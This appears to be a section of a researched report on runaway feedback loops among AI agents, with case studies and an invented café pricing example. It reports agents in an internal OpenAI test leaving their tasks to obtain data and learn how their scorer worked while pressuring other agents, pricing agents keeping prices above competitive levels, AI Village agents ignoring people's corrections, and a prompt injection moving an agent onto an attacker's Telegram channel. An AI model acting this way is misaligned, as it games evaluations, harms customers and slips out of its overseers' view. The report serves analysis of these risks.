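The attack spread from agent to agent. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face. After a second agent repeated the method and posted the result, hundreds of others left their projects and joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. If each agent had thought of the attack independently, their starting times would probably have been scattered over several days.

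The agents' written reasoning supports this explanation. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but cited helping their "peers" or the group's research as a reason to join. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the full report, says the most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked. Agents also recruited each other directly. Some approached agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments that could make those agents fail their own tasks.

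A fault shared by copies of the same model probably made the spread faster. Most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, while another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5%. Copies of one model are likely to react alike when they read the same post. Comparing agents with and without access to the board would be the best way to separate this effect from the influence of other agents. METR's data don't allow that comparison because they cover only agents that used the board at some point.

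It is harder to say whether the attack was a runaway loop. Messages per hour peaked on 11 July. Early the next day a large share of the agents, including all the attack's main organisers, stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. By then the attack had produced little that helped the agents cheat. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

Outside events therefore did much to end the attack, as the definition of a runaway loop requires. But it would have had to slow anyway, because more than nine in ten of the established agents had already joined and each had a limited computing budget. The agents had also developed some limits of their own, using signals such as "HOLD" and "STOP" to keep out of each other's way, although these didn't always work.

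Measuring the loop gain would require counting how many further messages each message caused while the number of running agents stayed the same. The existing records might allow this for a few hours at a time. They include about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, but these were so long that Wijk and colleagues used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of them. A small fraction of the activity is also missing from the records.

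OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unapproved message boards in training since May, but the investigation didn't cover this. The July incident is strong evidence that agents can draw each other into joint action on a large scale. But it happened during an internal test, so it doesn't show how often this occurs among agents that customers use.

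### A $50,000 loop with one agent

The largest bill in these cases came from an agent that wasn't interacting with another agent. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that, with no attacker involved, made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted the company's business transactions.

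Help Net Security attributes the case to the latest *AI Risk and Resilience* report from Mandiant, Google's cybersecurity business. That report covers events from May 2026, so it is newer than the 9 March edition, *AI risk and resilience* (2026).

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds details that he attributes to the Mandiant report. The agent's job was to resolve discrepancies in a financial company's accounts. It reached a damaged record, the tool for formatting that record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct it. Churchill's company, Workloft, runs its own agents and promotes its way of controlling them, so these details need checking against the Mandiant report.

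On either account, this was a single faulty automated system. An interaction loop would have needed a second system, such as a program that responded to the agent's corrections by damaging the record again, as Cyberbot II kept damaging the references that AnomieBOT repaired.

The agent made more than four calls a second, so many of them probably ran at the same time, since a large language model usually takes longer than a quarter of a second to answer. Each call cost about $3.30 on average, enough at $5 per million tokens for a model to read about 660,000 tokens, or some 500,000 words. Either each call carried a very large amount of text, or the bill included other expensive services.

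The relay between Ash and Flux lasted more than 200 times as long but probably cost a few dollars. Its agents wrote about 280 tokens an hour. A one-day limit on exchanges would have ended the relay, but containing the accounting agent would have required a limit on calls or spending. At the same average price per call, a cap of 500 calls an hour would have kept its bill to about $1,700.

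## What do the older cases predict for agents that deal with each other?

Ash and Flux exchanged messages for nine days because a researcher told them to. The case for expecting such loops when nobody asks for them is an argument by analogy with repricers, mail responders and wiki bots. It has four premises:

1. Agents will take each other's outputs as inputs.
2. Some pairs will have a loop gain of at least 1, or no working stopping rule.
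3. Owners won't see those pairs coming.
4. People will check more slowly than the loops run.

If all four are true, some pairs of agents will enter runaway feedback loops. How many will do so, and how much harm they will cause first, are separate questions.

### Agents that react to each other

Reid and colleagues point to large retailers whose "agentic pricing" systems change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. Shoppers are getting agents too. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets customers of two banks authorise an agent to complete purchases.

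But most language-model agents don't yet interact this way. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents on purpose. Where a customer-service system contains several agents, one usually hands the query to the next, with no path back to the first, and often only one is active at a time. Walmart uses agents to negotiate with its suppliers, but the suppliers still negotiate through people.

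Agents can also form a loop that nobody designed. Two employees' agents may edit the same document, calendar or codebase, much as Wikipedia's bots edited the same articles.

### Missed endings

An agent that answers every message has a gain of 1, even if nobody chose it, so whether an exchange ends depends largely on whether the agents recognise when they have finished. In 2025 Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types, including needless repetition and problems with ending a task. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the team used more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven popular multi-agent toolkits. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes what seems to be an earlier version of the study, with five toolkits and 150 tasks.

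*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list of failures to newer models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. Repeated steps accounted for 15.7%, failing to notice that a task was complete for 12.4%, and stopping too early for 6.2%. These are probably percentages of all the faults found rather than of runs, because repetition appeared in well over half of Gemini-3-Flash's runs.

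Repetition was also more common in that model's successful runs (71%) than in its failed ones (59%). Some repetition is an agent trying again, so a strict cap on repeated steps could stop runs that were about to succeed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later classification, covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't help distinguish useful from harmful repetition.

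An agent that keeps repeating itself may not produce an error message. According to *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), such a system tends to fail through a timeout or an unexplained deadlock. A timeout is a crude stopping rule, but it doesn't rely on the agent to stop itself.

The best evidence that agents usually stop comes from the software company Salesforce. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents, most between a customer's agent and a seller's. The agents booked hotel rooms, bought cars and arranged business supplies. Each agent had a tool for ending the conversation, and 93% of the conversations ended with the task completed, often in fewer than ten turns.

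However, the researchers cut off any conversation once each agent had taken 12 turns, so no exchange could go on forever. A purchase also has an obvious end, unlike an instruction to keep a supplier informed.

Even a very low failure rate can matter, because endless conversations accumulate. Suppose agents start a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 never ends. That adds 100 endless conversations a day, so after a month 3,000 are running at once unless something stops them.

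### Prices that rise and stay high

Pricing agents give a more direct test of loop gain. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language-model agents set prices for competing firms over many rounds. After each round, an agent saw every firm's price and the demand for its own product. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-term profit, but didn't mention collusion or reveal that its rival was a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

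Pairs of agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and the wording of their instructions affected how far above. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could sell more. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to what a monopolist would have earned.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a run and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that concern about price wars helps keep prices up. The main results also held for GPT-5.2, a newer model, at a high reasoning setting.

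These prices were bad for customers, but they didn't rise without limit. An agent that can see its sales has a reason to stop raising its price. Suppose two sellers charge the same price for a product that costs $20 to supply, and together they sell 100 items minus one for every dollar of the price. Their combined profit is $1,600 at $60, $1,500 at $70 and $1,200 at $80, so they lose money by going above $60. The booksellers' pricing rules apparently didn't depend on sales.

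When one agent cut its price, the other tended to respond with low prices for several rounds, but less strongly each time. This is consistent with a loop gain below 1. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) follows up this work by looking for ways to reduce the collusion.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger market, a Microsoft simulation in which up to 100 customers' agents bought from 300 businesses' agents. When a perfect search tool gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search tool, results were worse and tended to worsen further as the tool returned more businesses.

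In the simulation, customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the product. This could cause an arms race, because businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their offers, and each time one became faster, its rivals would have a reason to do the same. The simulation couldn't show a price spiral, because the agents didn't learn from earlier deals.

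Bansal and colleagues predict this race, but they did not let businesses compete on speed. A marketplace could remove the incentive to send offers faster by holding all offers for a minute and then delivering them together in random order.

### Pairs that nobody tested

A company may build an agent to serve people and not notice when a customer sends an agent instead. Reid and colleagues warn that the company can then be part of a multi-agent system it never planned. It can't easily test that system because it has no access to the customer's agent. It can use copies of its own agent as stand-ins, but the results depend on how closely the copies resemble the customer's agent.

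But an owner can set a useful limit without predicting the other agent. A price ceiling, for example, works whichever rival a program is following. This is the best reply to the claim that unexpected pairs of agents will cause runaway loops.

It is less convincing when every agent stays within its owner's limits. Reid and colleagues give the example of a market, such as insurance, where many customers' agents switch to whichever company is cheapest. The sudden demand leads that company to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next company, which then raises its own. Every purchase is sensible for the customer, but the companies repeatedly gain and lose a surge of business. Only someone who can see the whole market is likely to recognise the cycle.

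### More approvals than people can check

Suppose a company's 200 agents each ask for approval ten times an hour. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each request, the company needs 17 reviewers working without a break to keep up. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers can also gradually lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. They suggest secretly adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

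Software can handle cheap, reversible actions on its own and send large purchases to a person for approval. A marketplace can also make deals binding only after a waiting period, which gives people time to cancel them. This brings the loop closer to human speed, but speed is part of what made agents attractive.

Slow checking only affects how much damage a loop does, and an automatic cap can limit that damage while the reviewer is asleep.

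### What language models change

The booksellers' programs had no way to detect that $23.7 million was an absurd price for a book about flies. A language-model agent might detect this and stop, but its flexibility can also remove limits that a fixed rule would have kept.

In the Salesforce conversations, some customers' agents began to behave like sellers, a failure that Shekkizhar and colleagues call echoing. In one hotel booking, the customer's agent started using the hotel's language and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

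A buyer and a seller normally push a price in opposite directions. If the buyer's agent starts arguing for the seller, both agents push it up, which can increase loop gain, and the customer's budget may no longer hold the price down.

In the three buying and selling settings, echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model. GPT-5 had rates of 2% to 10% across the settings, while Gemini-2.5-Flash had rates of 64% to 73%. Models that reasoned before answering echoed only slightly less often than those that didn't (32.8% versus 37.7%). Telling an agent to represent only the customer's interests helped in some cases but didn't solve the problem.

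Echoing typically began around the eighth turn, so longer negotiations are riskier. Requiring each agent to state its role in every message reduced the echoing rate to 9%, but the researchers did not test this on the Gemini models, which included the worst performer. GPT-4o, another language model, identified the cases of echoing and agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have different rates.

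Agents can also invent a goal and pass it on. AI Village is a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, according to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Claude created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four of them searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A person finally ended the search.

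Neither a repricer nor a mail responder could have started that search. The mistake also spread even though the group included models from different companies.

A language-model agent can also move to a channel that its owner isn't watching. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, in which hidden instructions made an agent set up a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. A limit on email replies would not apply to an exchange that had moved to Telegram.

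### Are ordinary limits enough?

Reid and colleagues treat interaction between agents as a danger in its own right, as does the survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Many of their remedies depend on whoever runs the shared marketplace. These include compulsory delays before a deal takes effect, monitoring across all the agents, and automatic pauses when too many act in unison. They acknowledge that the infrastructure for such monitoring doesn't exist on the open internet.

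A more optimistic view is that spending caps, marketplace rules and competent models will be enough. Current practice gives this view some support, since companies mostly give customer-facing agents narrow tasks and little freedom. GitHub's engineers, quoted by Reid and colleagues, blame unreliable coordination between agents on "missing structure, not model capability". If they are right, ordinary engineering could solve much of the problem, for example by replacing free-form messages with forms that have required fields.

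The evidence that better models will solve the problem is weaker. In the Microsoft simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every attempt at manipulation, while hidden instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments. But in some tests Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time, and GPT-5.2 still kept prices above the competitive level. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove the failures they found, because some come from how people organise the agents.

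Spending caps work best when whoever sets them also pays for the loop. A company has good reason to limit its own cloud bill, but much less reason to limit a price that its agent and a rival's agent are keeping profitably high, so customers would have to rely on the marketplace or a regulator to limit it.

### An illustrative case: two agents and a case of coffee

In this invented example, a café's purchasing agent buys one case of coffee a week from a roaster's sales agent, and the last case cost $50. The sales agent always asks for 10% more than the last price paid. If the café's agent refuses, the sales agent offers the last price again. The café's agent accepts anything up to $60, and neither agent has a rule for giving up.

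In the first week the café pays $55. In the second, the sales agent asks for $60.50, the café's agent refuses, and the sales agent then offers $55, which the café's agent accepts. The same happens every week after that. Each other row in the table changes one feature of this arrangement.

| Change | What happens | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | The café pays $55 every week | Settles |
| After a refusal, the sales agent offers 10% less than the last price paid | The price moves between about $49 and $60 | Cycle |
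| The café's agent accepts up to 15% more than the last price paid, with no fixed limit | The price reaches $130 in week 10 and about $7,100 in week 52 | Growth |
| The roaster won't sell below $62 | The sales agent keeps offering $62 and the café's agent keeps refusing | Endless exchange |

In the last row, the $60 limit caps the price but not the number of messages. If each round of offer and refusal takes 20 seconds and costs one cent, the agents will go through 4,320 rounds a day and spend about $43 without buying the $62 case of coffee. A rule to stop after five refusals would end the exchange, and a person could then decide whether to pay more or find another roaster.

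In the growth case, ordering every hour instead of every week would bring the price to $7,100 in just over two days.

A common-sense price limit might help, but perhaps not soon enough. Suppose the café's agent refuses any price more than ten times the original $50. It pays $492 in week 24 and refuses $542 in week 25. By then the café has spent about $4,870 on coffee that would have cost $1,200 at the original price. An agent that compares each price only with the previous invoice would never detect the runaway price, because every increase is 10%.

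If the café adds the $60 limit after week 20, when the price is $336, the sales agent will keep offering $336 and the café's agent will keep refusing indefinitely. The café therefore needs both a price limit and a rule for giving up.

The café can also enforce the $60 limit in its payment system, which would reject anything higher whatever the two agents agree. If the limit is only an instruction to the café's agent, an agent that starts to favor the roaster may agree to pay more.
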